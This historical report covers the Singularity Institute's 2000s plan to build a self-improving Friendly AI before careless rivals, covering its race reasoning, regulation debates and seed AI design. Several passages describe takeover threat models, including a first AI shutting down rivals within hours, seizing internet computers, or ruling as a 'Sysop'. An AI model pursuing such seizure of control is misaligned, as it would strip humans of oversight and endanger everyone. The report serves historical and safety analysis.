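# The Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly seed AI first, 2000 to 2013

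## What the Singularity Institute was and how its plan began

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit that planned in the 2000s to build a machine more intelligent than any human and to give it reliably good goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded it on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. For most of the years in between, Yudkowsky expected that somebody would eventually build an AI able to improve itself, and that nobody would be able to correct it once it had surpassed its makers. He therefore wanted a few exceptional people to build such an AI first and to make it one that would benefit humanity.

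The Institute grew out of internet mailing lists. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met on the Extropians' list, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the Institute. The Extropians were an online circle of libertarian technology enthusiasts in the 1990s. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as prominent members. In March 1999 Yudkowsky started a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than human. Some months later, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked the Extropians how two older futurist institutes had found their first funders and become non-profits, and added that nobody should take the question as a promise. The SL4 list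 followed in February 2000. The Institute used it for years to announce papers and appointments, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki.

The organisation stayed tiny. In April 2001 Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians list that work on Flare, a programming language meant for AI, could not start until the Institute had at least one full-time person to run it. The Institute's second full-time employee, executive director Tyler Emerson, arrived only in March 2004, and a three-month fundraising drive later that year raised $35,000. When the Institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in February 2005, it had two official researchers, Yudkowsky and the British software engineer Michael Wilson.

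### The basic terms

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can reason and act across roughly the whole range of tasks that humans can. A program that only plays chess is not an AGI. Yudkowsky wanted to reach superhuman AGI by first writing a seed AI, which might be quite limited initially but would be designed to understand and rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. He described the idea in almost those words in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* (2000), a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology.

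A seed AI would become more capable through recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a program may get better at chess without getting better at redesigning chess programs. If the improvements came fast enough, the AI would go from about human level to far above it before people could respond, perhaps in days or hours. This is called a hard takeoff. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee a hard takeoff, because each improvement might also be harder to find than the last.

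Friendly AI was the Institute's term for an AI whose actions benefit humans and whose goals remain beneficial as it grows more capable. The capital letter distinguishes this technical sense from ordinary friendliness. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a future AI's actions would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". "Uncaring" is the most important of these words, because an Unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals are not tied to human good, and its makers would be more likely to produce it through carelessness than through malice.

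### "The Plan to Singularity"

MIRI now gives the founding goal on its history page as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI; safety was not the original aim. Yudkowsky had already been working towards that goal. In a June 1999 message about his seed AI concept, he called building such an AI his life's goal and listed what he needed: massive hardware, volunteer programmers able to write a new kind of software, and a computing community with the will to do it (Yudkowsky, 1999).

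Six months later he turned the list into a strategy. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target date for a working seed AI and said that 2005 would be better. He based the deadline on nanotechnology, which would build machines at the scale of molecules. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through war, and saw a superhuman AI as the way to prevent that. He hardly treated the AI itself as a danger, and wrote that it would enhance itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next".

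He did not think a private team could do the work alone. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI in the open, as they had developed Linux. The first products would be deliberately mundane, starting with an intelligent debugger that would help programmers find mistakes. By his figure, information technology made up half of all capital expenditure in the United States, so he expected a tool that made software cheaper to pay for itself and an industry to form around it. Companies and volunteers would then contribute improvements to the shared design. His model for what such a program might do was Eurisko, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which had found new solutions in game-playing and circuit design. The last stage would be the seed AI itself, which he called the Last Program, running on rented supercomputers.

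The proposed Singularity Institute would have a supporting role. It would pay for the first prototype, handle legal matters and the websites, and fund the final project, which would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. Yudkowsky also wanted the Institute's supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it came, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or China if necessary.

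On 1 September 2000, five weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He explained in a note at the top that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. The industry might be unnecessary, the Institute did not intend to develop in the open, and a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

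### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The hurry made sense only if a superintelligence would turn out to be good. Yudkowsky had an argument for this, or rather an argument that one need not worry about it, which he had worked out in 1997. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs it with some pain. Suppose there is a probability p that life has meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, and a probability 1 − p that it has none, so that every outcome is worth zero. If V(a) is the value of an action a in the case where life has meaning, its expected value is

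p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice between them, and one may as well act as if life has meaning. Humans have failed for millennia to find that meaning, but a superintelligence could, so the right thing to do is to build one. Anyone who objects that the machine might exterminate humanity implies either that extermination is right or that nothing is, in which case building the machine is not wrong either.

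The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no reason why the machine should act on V. Yudkowsky later realized he had assumed that an argument able to compel any mind to act would be the same thing as what humans mean by "right". If a mind can be extremely intelligent and want something else, the superintelligence may work out everything there is to know about morality and still not be motivated by it.

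Yudkowsky came to see this gradually. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), his first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor. Some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life had no meaning, which would give them a reason to back a rival project that respected their wish. Yudkowsky could not bear the thought of people fighting over the Singularity. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute, would also presumably rather not die, and it seemed dishonest to take his money for a project that ignored that preference. So Yudkowsky began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI in case superintelligences did not derive one themselves.

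For a while this changed little else. He recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that in 2001 he still saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. He no longer assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, but he still meant the Institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

Yudkowsky broke with his earlier thinking in 2002, because of a science-fiction story that he never finished. The story needed a mindless physical effect that forced a certain outcome and so determined the events leading up to it. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this imaginary device gave him a third case. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how he drew from all three the general idea of an optimization process, which squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI of this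 kind has a model that connects its possible actions to their outcomes and a utility function that ranks those outcomes, and it steers towards the highest-ranked one. It works as well with a terrible ranking as with a good one.

When he looked back at his 1997 design in this light, he concluded that if it had been coherent enough to do anything, it would certainly have wiped out humanity. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He had written no such AI, but he took no comfort in that. "I had proposed and intended to build the gun," he wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He decided that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code, though he thought this would lose him a good deal of standing among people who wanted to build AGI. He also concluded that being more careful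 than every rival project would not be enough, since the best project available could still make a fatal mistake.

This account comes from Yudkowsky himself, writing six years afterwards in a series of essays meant to teach readers how to reason. He warns that he is not sure of the order of events or even of the years, and that he cannot stand to reread his old writing. Records from the time support the early part. When McCullagh (2001) profiled him for *Wired* in April 2001, in *Making HAL Your Pal*, Yudkowsky had spent eight months on an essay about what happens when computers become far smarter than people, so he had started it in about August 2000. The records fit less well with his explanation for giving up open-source development. In the 2008 essays, he presents it as the one change of strategy that followed from seeing AI as dangerous. In a note he added to the plan at the time, he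 attributed the change largely to technical progress on seed AI and did not mention danger. His worry about safety may have reshaped the strategy more slowly than he remembered, which would fit his complaint that he changed his mind too gradually.

### The resulting plan

He did not conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. He concluded that nobody should start one before understanding it. The Institute's papers and announcements up to 2004 add up to a plan of five steps:

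1. Raise money from donors for a small private team of unusually able people.
2. Solve the theory: how a general intelligence works, and how its goals can stay the same while it rewrites itself.
3. Write the seed AI according to that theory.
4. Give it a goal that is good for humanity. From 2004 Yudkowsky's candidate was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that the AI do what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and thought better.
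5. Start it before anyone else starts a self-improving AI without such a goal.

The change of mind altered the order of the second and third steps. In 2001 the Institute needed only money before it could start programming, but after 2002 it also needed the missing theory.

### Whether the Institute meant to build the AI itself

The Institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its primary purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the Timelines wiki; the wording changed in 2007. When the Institute gained its tax exemption in April 2001, Yudkowsky announced the news in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's site. He wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI. According to the same notice, it was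 also beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects, so even then it hoped to have an effect in other ways besides building an AI.

Judging by its documents, the Institute was preparing to build its AI in 2004. Yudkowsky's paper on CEV was a set of working notes on what the AI should do. He joked at the start that it was current as of May and should not become badly obsolete until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight". On 1 June the Institute published *Becoming a Seed AI Programmer*, a kind of job description for the development team. According to the Wikipedia copy, by November 2005 the Institute was tentatively planning to use C++ or Java once full-scale work began. It had shelved its own programming language, Flare, after deciding that inventing one only reflected ignorance of the underlying theory. As late as 2011, Yudkowsky told an interviewer that he intended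 to write a book on rationality, study mathematics for at least a year, and then finish the decision theory of self-modifying systems, implement it and run the AI.

People who knew the organisation later have found this hard to believe. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had argued against the plan since 2004, criticised MIRI's plan of about 2013 "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world" in the post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared, asked in the comments how far this had ever been MIRI's primary plan. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade. In that time, he wrote, they had mainly tried to make technical progress on giving AI the right goals, build a research field around the problem, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions.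 He said that a period of confidential research, which he knew less well, might have been different. He could not rule out that MIRI had also planned to build such a system itself, but he thought it fairly unlikely and objected to calling it common knowledge.

Wei Dai replied that the debate was more than twelve years old and that people at MIRI had probably had different intentions, with Yudkowsky the most eager to build an AI himself and the most powerful. He also changed the disputed phrase to "a world-altering Friendly AI". In a footnote he added a passage that another commenter had found, according to which Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", as the creator of Friendly AI.

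The two sides are mostly talking about different years. Habryka's decade of close contact began around 2015, and he wondered whether the plan dated from before then. The tax forms and the 2001 announcement leave little doubt that in the 2000s the Institute existed to build the AI, and its most influential member still said in 2011 that he intended to build it. There is less evidence about how many of his colleagues shared that intention by then. The phrase "take over the world" was Wei Dai's, and he withdrew it. An intention to build the AI also doesn't mean that a project was under way, and five years after its founding the Institute was still only tentatively choosing a programming language.

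## Why the plan was a race to build Friendly AI first

The last step of the plan was to start a Friendly AI before anyone else started a self-improving AI with carelessly chosen goals. Yudkowsky had given his reasons for the hurry by June 2001, in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. He later recalled that he still saw Friendly AI that year as a contingency plan for an unlikely event, but the chapter is gloomier. In it, he classed most forms of Unfriendly AI as an existential risk, Nick Bostrom's term for a danger that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects.

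He did not believe that humanity could avoid such risks altogether, so he wanted people to compare them. Someone who finds every existential risk equally unacceptable, he wrote, may reject a plan that accepts a 20% risk in favor of one with a supposed 5% chance of escaping all danger and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The second plan carries an 86% chance of disaster (0.95 × 0.9). He thought this mistake explained much of the appeal of proposals to stop AI altogether.

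### Cheaper computing and careless builders

Nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need, but Yudkowsky thought that more intelligent researchers could build one with much less. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and that figure was doubling every couple of years. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line far above the human level, slowly sinking as hardware improved, and the leading AI projects as a row of peaks beneath it. The first AI would arrive when the line reached the highest peak.

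Better hardware makes it easier to build an AI but not to make it Friendly, which takes a suitable architecture, the right content and a deep understanding of both. Yudkowsky believed that in 2001 building the AI was still the harder part. He thought anyone who could build one that ran on a Pentium III, an ordinary desktop processor of the time, would be far more intelligent than he was, and he hoped they would also know far more about Friendliness. He expected that Friendliness would eventually become the harder part, and that people would be able to build an AI without being able to make it safe.

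He listed five "dynamics" that would decide how dangerous this became:

1. The intelligence required to create AI, which falls as computing power grows.
2. The intelligence required to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which stays the same however much computing power there is.
3. The intelligence required to apply such a theory.
4. The intelligence required to accept that Friendliness is necessary.
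5. How much researchers' intelligence affects progress in AI, compared with funding and luck.

If the most intelligent researchers are still ahead when building AI becomes easier than making it Friendly, humanity will be safer but still at risk. If money matters more than intelligence, safety will depend on how many AI researchers have learned and accepted a theory of Friendliness. Applying a published theory presumably takes less ability than inventing one, so a theory that came early and spread widely could make even second-rate projects safer. In 2001 the Institute was therefore racing against the falling price of computing at least as much as against any particular rival.

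Delay would carry other risks. More hardware would let a seed AI improve itself faster, and might let it start doing so at a lower level of intelligence. With what Yudkowsky called supersaturated computing power, such as one machine with a thousand times the power of a human brain, somebody might create an AI by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should come soon after AI first became feasible. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) turned the argument into a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He wrote it as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008.

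The Institute later put less weight on hardware. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that AI was probably a software problem that needed new insight and that Moore's law, the steady growth in what a chip can do, would not solve alone. If so, the skill needed to build AI does not fall on a predictable schedule, and waiting a few years may not make many more people able to build it. In their account, hardware still mattered for what would happen after AI was built, because if the software came late, there might be plenty of computers to run many copies of the AI at high speed.

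### The cost of Friendliness

A careful project can win such a race only if its precautions do not slow it down much. Yudkowsky predicted that even a project devoted entirely to reaching the Singularity would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If he was right, a careless rival would gain little by skipping that work, and differences in funding or talent would matter more.

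Competition nevertheless affected the design. Yudkowsky wanted a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would slow its own improvement so that the programmers could check it and catch up. He added that the ascent had to be fast enough that a careless project would not gain a significant advantage. A project with a short lead would therefore have less time for checking and would have to give up part of its safety margin, even if the programming itself took little effort.

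He also wrote that the estimate would fail if researchers had supersaturated computing power. They could then produce an AI by directed evolution, generating huge numbers of programs and keeping those that worked best, without understanding the result. Friendliness would be somewhat harder to achieve this way, and it would take up most of the programmers' effort because the rest would require so little work. Any project that skipped Friendliness would finish ahead of the others. Humanity might then survive ten competing first-rank projects, he wrote, "but not a hundred".

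Every project would have to be careful. If, for illustration, each project independently had a 95% chance of taking the necessary precautions, the chance that all of them did would be about 60% with ten projects (0.95^10) and about 0.6% with a hundred (0.95^100).

### Why not regulate AI or give it up?

Yudkowsky opposed regulation because of who would write the rules. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to handle Friendliness well. A committee or the US Congress would instead impose whatever sounded plausible to its members. Nearly all the proposals he had heard were for "unbreakable" restraints in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought they came from imagining an AI with a human urge to dominate, which its makers would have to control. People who thought this way would see a seed AI's ability to rewrite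 itself as a loophole, although his whole design depended on it. He thought a review board could help if one of the leading projects was even less competent than the board, but it would also force its ideas on all the others.

Yudkowsky also thought a Friendliness law would be hard to enforce. An inspector could check whether a program had a required feature, but not whether the programmers had deceived themselves when they justified what they taught the AI. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code in cleanly separated parts. A programmer who didn't understand the idea would obey by writing code that only looked modular. Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how a project was doing. He also worried that an official theory would stop better ones from replacing it, and he expected to improve on his own theory.

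The point about talent is weaker than the point about enforcement. Yudkowsky was a gifted researcher who had once meant to build a superintelligence without a theory of Friendliness. His 2006 chapter also gives a reason not to rely on the leaders of the field. He wrote that AI researchers did not see Friendly AI as part of their problem, and that as of January 2006 he had found no major works on the subject to cite.

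In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Wired* the relinquishment of AI and nanotechnology, which meant giving them up entirely. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's constant use of the word "we", because humanity was not united enough to make such a decision. Opponents of cloning can succeed by keeping it rare, but a ban on self-improving AI fails if anyone builds one even once. Computing power would meanwhile keep growing, bringing AI within reach of countries outside the ban, then smaller groups, then a lone hacker, and eventually someone might create it by accident. Yudkowsky wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe that it could give up improving computers.

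He also thought a failed attempt would do harm. It would drive AI projects out of public sight, give the lead to people less likely to care about Friendliness, and hinder the spread of safety theory, but do little to slow the growth of computing power.

He chose what he called selective support, which means deciding which technology should come first and speeding it up. A ban does nothing until its supporters have enough political power to impose it, whereas every contribution to a favoured project helps a little. The Institute would run its own Friendly AI project, urge other AI projects to adopt Friendliness, and spread the theory as widely as it could. For this purpose, it mattered little whether the Institute or somebody else finished first, as long as the winner's AI was Friendly.

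Nanotechnology was his original reason for haste, and it remained one. He thought a Friendly AI would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the dangers of AI. He therefore wanted Friendly AI to come first, regardless of which technology was more dangerous in itself.

### Strategies for everyone, for a majority or for a few

Yudkowsky generalized this preference in the 2006 chapter by dividing ways of reducing risk into three classes, according to how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, so a single defector can ruin it. A majority strategy needs most of a large body, such as the voters of a country or the member states of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place. He thought that unanimous strategies were unworkable and that majority strategies sometimes succeeded,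 but usually after decades of effort. He considered raising a hundred million dollars for a local project hard, but much easier than changing global politics.

Halting a technology usually requires everyone to cooperate, and slowing it down requires a majority, while a small group can speed up a technology it likes by acting locally. The local strategy is not necessarily right for AI, though, because it might not be enough. Yudkowsky considered what kind of world each strategy would suit. A majority strategy, in which most builders are careful, is enough if the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage alone and many Friendly AIs can protect people against a few Unfriendly ones. In such a world he could see a use for laws, such as one requiring researchers to publish their plans for keeping an AI Friendly. His objection to regulation was therefore less sweeping than in 2001.

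He thought a world with what he called a first-mover effect was more likely. In such a world, the character of the first AI past some threshold settles the future. For this to happen, that AI must be able to destroy humanity if it is Unfriendly. If it is Friendly, it must be able to keep humanity safe, either by stopping hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, or in some other way.

He offered several possible thresholds. One is the point at which self-improvement sustains itself, with each improvement leading on average to more than one other, and the AI becomes superintelligent within weeks. Another is rapid control over matter. For example, one AI might solve protein folding three days before its rival, invent nanotechnology six hours before it, and use those six hours to shut the rival down. A third is being the first to absorb the computers on the internet and then denying them to any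 other AI.

A first-mover effect makes a local strategy possible in principle, because someone has to get Friendly AI right only once, in one place. It also makes the task very hard, because they have to succeed on the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

Yudkowsky had already argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that a world with many independent superintelligences would not last. He imagined each new seed AI becoming the ruler of its own community. Most of them might be good, but eventually one would be an aggressor and would devour everyone not protected by an existing superintelligence. He therefore expected the first Friendly AI to become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that would prevent anyone from creating an aggressor. The AI would take on this role only if it concluded that the alternatives were worse, not because programmers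 had designed it to.

### A toy model of the race

A simple calculation shows how a careful project's chance of finishing first depends on both the time Friendliness takes and the speed of its rivals. The calculation is this report's own, not Yudkowsky's, and its numbers are only for illustration. Suppose that each year there is a probability q that some careless project succeeds, and that a careful project needs T years. The careful project finishes first if no careless one succeeds in that time, which has probability (1 − q)^T.

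If an AI would take ten years to build without any work on Friendliness, adding 10% for Friendliness would make it eleven. Yudkowsky's estimate implies roughly that increase, assuming calendar time scales with programmer-hours. If Friendliness takes as much time as everything else combined, the project would take twenty years.

| Length of the project | Careless rivals succeed with 2% probability a year | Careless rivals succeed with 10% probability a year |
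|---|---|---|
| 10 years, no safety work | 82% | 35% |
| 11 years, 10% burden | 80% | 31% |
| 20 years, doubled duration | 67% | 12% |

The top row is only a benchmark, since a project that does no safety work is itself careless. With slow rivals, the 10% burden lowers the careful project's chance of winning by two percentage points, and even doubling the duration leaves it a two-in-three chance. With fast rivals, the 10% burden is still tolerable, but doubling the duration cuts the chance from about one in three to one in eight. The argument for racing thus depends on Friendliness adding little to the project's duration, and more so the faster the rivals are.

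Yudkowsky's reasoning about hardware implies that q, the yearly chance that a careless project succeeds, should also rise over time. If q starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point each year, a careful project that needs ten, eleven or twenty years has a 51%, 45% or 8% chance of finishing first. Each extra year comes at the end, when careless success is most likely. The model also leaves out whether the careful project's AI would really be Friendly, so each figure is an upper limit on the chance that the race ends well through that project.

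### Was the extra work small?

The ten-to-one estimate covers only the labour of implementing a Friendly architecture and supplying its content. In the same passage, Yudkowsky allowed that Friendly AI might require great depth of understanding, even compared with creating AI. The estimate does not include the time needed to reach that understanding. This omission seemed minor in 2001, but after 2002 the Institute lacked the theory it needed, and nobody could say how long it would take to find.

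By 2006 Yudkowsky had also given a reason to expect that the rest would take a lot of work. He wrote that nobody could invent a Friendliness module when it was first needed and add it to a finished design. Two of the most successful AI techniques, neural networks and evolutionary programming, seemed unsuitable to him. Users could not see how a neural network reached its decisions, and evolutionary programming did not exactly preserve its makers' goal. In the worst case, the available techniques would be enough to build an Unfriendly AI, but nobody could use them to build a Friendly one without redoing thirty years of research.

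A rival willing to use existing methods would then start decades ahead, an advantage far greater than 10%. The Institute never got far enough to measure the ratio, but its later reasoning supports the bottom row of the table more than the middle one. In that case, a small team could have won only if it had insight that its competitors could not buy, or if those competitors were a long way from success.

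### Was restriction impossible?

Yudkowsky made a good case that a permanent, worldwide ban would fail, since a single holdout could defeat it. His case that slowing AI down would be useless was weaker. He argued that delay would not make Friendliness easier, because its difficulty does not fall as computing power grows. But delay also gives theorists more time to work, and Yudkowsky himself expected to improve his theory "with time and experience". A delay would help if it slowed the builders more than the theorists. He predicted the opposite, but this was a guess about politics, based mainly on his low opinion of public debate about technology.

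Restricting AI research also helps more if Friendliness takes a lot of extra time. In the toy model, cutting the careless projects' yearly chance of finishing from 10% to 5% raises a twenty-year project's chance of finishing first from 12% to 36%, slightly more than halving the project's length would. A rule would not have to bind everyone to have this effect, but it would not help if it slowed the careful project just as much.

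The Institute's position had softened somewhat by 2010, when Yudkowsky and colleagues replied to Joy that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce", rather than impossible. They also wanted research on international cooperation, to help avoid an arms race that might be won by whoever was most willing to sacrifice safety for speed. Their main approach was still to promote Friendly AI.

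### Does the first AI decide everything?

Much of the argument about this premise concerned the hard takeoff, which the economist Robin Hanson doubted, but the two questions can be separated. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter, finds some of his claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. The reviewer added that the argument resting on those claims requires only that being first brings an important advantage, which depends only weakly on speed. One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports this. He called humans a first mover because chimpanzees were only slightly behind in evolutionary terms, yet humans ended up with all the technology, even though this took much longer than a few weeks.

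The reviewer's weaker condition is enough to make AI dangerous, but not quite enough for the Institute's plan. Yudkowsky needed the first AI to be both Friendly and able to deal with every later AI, including those built by people who rejected its goals. If the leading AI had an important advantage but could not deal with all the others, careless projects would remain dangerous after the race, and the behavior of most builders would matter again.

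Yudkowsky's answer was to prepare for the harder case. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely outcome, though not certain, and an AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden jump should also stay Friendly through a slow climb. If no jump came, the Institute could switch to a strategy of making most AIs Friendly. This argument is convincing for the theory, which other projects could also use, but less convincing for the organisation. A majority strategy takes decades by his own account and depends on persuading many other researchers, and a small private team that had spent those decades trying to finish first would be starting late.

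## How a small program was meant to become a superintelligence

Because a small private team could not write a superhuman mind line by line, Yudkowsky proposed a seed AI. The programmers would write only the initial program, which would then do most of the remaining work by improving itself.

In 2000, Yudkowsky decided that a private team might be able to build a seed AI without volunteers and a whole industry. He credited the second version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, so the case for a small team depended on his ideas about how to build a mind.

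### The first designs

*Coding a Transhuman AI* began as a reply to Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians. More was sure that people would one day build a human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead at once to a vastly superhuman one. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He tried to list the features of a seed AI that would affect whether More was right, and the list grew into a separate document. When Yudkowsky (1998) announced it on a mailing list that September, it was half finished and already 210 kilobytes long. Yudkowsky (2000) announced the second version with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In 2001 the design was retitled *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.

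The early design divided the AI into "domdules", or domain modules, each for one subject, such as chess or a company's cash flow. A domdule would let the AI represent the things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts served a purpose, and invent something new to meet a goal. Other parts of the AI, shared by all the domdules, would handle both goals and cause and effect.

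The most important domdule was the one for computer programs, which Yudkowsky called a codic cortex by analogy with the brain's visual cortex. He compared human programmers to blind painters working pixel by pixel. *What is a codic cortex?* (2000) explains that a person reads a tic-tac-toe program line by line and has to work out what the whole program does. An AI with a codic cortex might perceive that a program was modular as directly as people see that a knife is sharp. It could then become better than its makers at programming, the skill it needed to improve itself, while it was still less intelligent than they were in most other ways.

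In the 2000 plan, the AI would gradually gain access to all of its own workings. Programmers would write the first version by hand, with many shortcuts. A later "self-optimizing compiler" would translate freely between readable source code and the machine code that a processor runs, so the AI could access every part of the program. The last version, Elisson, would have none of the shortcuts. Once it showed real creativity, the Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps a couple of million dollars.

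Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly through the human level. He wanted a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, with a special microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He guessed that a superintelligence with this equipment would need between a couple of hours and a couple of weeks to develop machines that could build things atom by atom. He added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and might be completely wrong.

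### Five levels of a mind

The fullest account of the design came two years later, from Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. He thought a mind needed many specialised parts working together, and he arranged them in five levels, each built on the one below:

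1. **Code** is the program text and data structures that the programmers write. Its counterpart in humans is the neurons.
2. **Sensory modalities** are systems such as vision, which pick out features in raw input and can also work in reverse to produce mental images. Programmers would write these directly too, and an AI could have one for code instead of eyes.
3. **Concepts** are patterns that the AI draws from experience and stores. Once it has the concept "red", it can recognise red things and can also imagine red grass.
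4. **Thoughts** are temporary combinations of concepts, much like sentences, that build or change a mental image.
5. **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

Yudkowsky illustrated the levels by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid, noticed that its sharp edges could cut someone, and found that the edges in the image had already become smooth. The thought joined two concepts, and the visual modality turned them into a picture in which the sharp edges could be noticed. He offered the example to introduce the theory, not as evidence for it.

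He thought earlier researchers had gone wrong by programming the upper levels without the lower ones. They gave a computer the word "lightbulb", linked it to other words, and expected the computer to know what a light bulb was. He compared them to engineers who do not know how a computer adds and so store every sum as a separate fact. Storing the sums of all pairs of numbers with 32 binary digits would take about eighteen billion billion entries, whereas a short procedure that works on the digits produces every answer.

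This explains well why so many programs of the time were brittle, but it is far from a design that anyone could program. Yudkowsky conceded that his account described the parts without showing how to build them. The hardest part was probably the stored form of a concept, which had to match things in the world, combine with other concepts and be easy to learn from experience. He thought the difficulties of these three requirements multiplied each other.

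### How the program would take over the programming

A small team could still hope to save work because it did not have to follow evolution's order. Evolution produced very complex animal brains first and general intelligence last, so most of the human brain is poorly adapted to deliberate thought. Programmers could start with crude versions of all five levels, which together would make a "complete but imbecilic mind". They could then use whatever intelligence that mind had to help improve its parts.

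Yudkowsky described how the work of improving the AI would shift from the programmers to the AI itself. At first the AI would do no more than an optimizing compiler, a tool that makes a program run faster without changing its design. Then it would improve a few parts that it understood, too few to speed up the project noticeably. Later it would do a significant share of the work, but nearly all the creative ideas would still come from the programmers. Next it would make the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. His formal list stopped there because AI researchers treated anything further as taboo, but he said the obvious next steps were for the AI to equal the programmers and then overtake them.

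The next stage was open-ended self-improvement. An AI may run out of improvements that it is intelligent enough to find, but it can continue without human help if the improvements it has already made have raised its intelligence enough to find more. Yudkowsky compared the process to climbing a ladder on which each rung has to bring the next one within reach. He admitted that nobody knew at what level of ability the process would begin or how fast it would go.

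He also distinguished it from the growth of human knowledge, which he called weakly self-improving. New knowledge helps people discover more, but their brains stay about the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving because it could change the mind that makes the discoveries. It could also add hardware. By the figures he used, the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, grew about sixfold in the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Computing power that doubled every eighteen months would grow by the same factor in 3.9 years.

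All these advantages come late. Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement was "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", and that the programmers would probably do nearly all the effective work in the early stages. Self-improvement might turn a working but limited AI into a superintelligence, but the small team would first have to build that limited AI without much help from the program, a problem that had defeated the whole field for fifty years.

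### Flare and the missing seed AI

The Institute started with a programming language called Flare. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the project's formal launch on 24 July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, who hoped that Flare would greatly speed up work on the seed AI. The project's website listed a team of five, with Yudkowsky responsible for specifications and architecture. The Institute hoped to write the first line of code in late August.

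Flare was to be an "annotative" programming language, with both the program and its data written in XML, a text format that lets anyone attach labelled information to an item without disturbing the rest. An AI could use these labels to record what it had noticed about a piece of code, including its own. According to KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky said the language would let an AI "introspect and tinker with" its source code. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) opened with the heading "Earth needs Flare" and promised that the language would solve problems that no other language could realistically solve.

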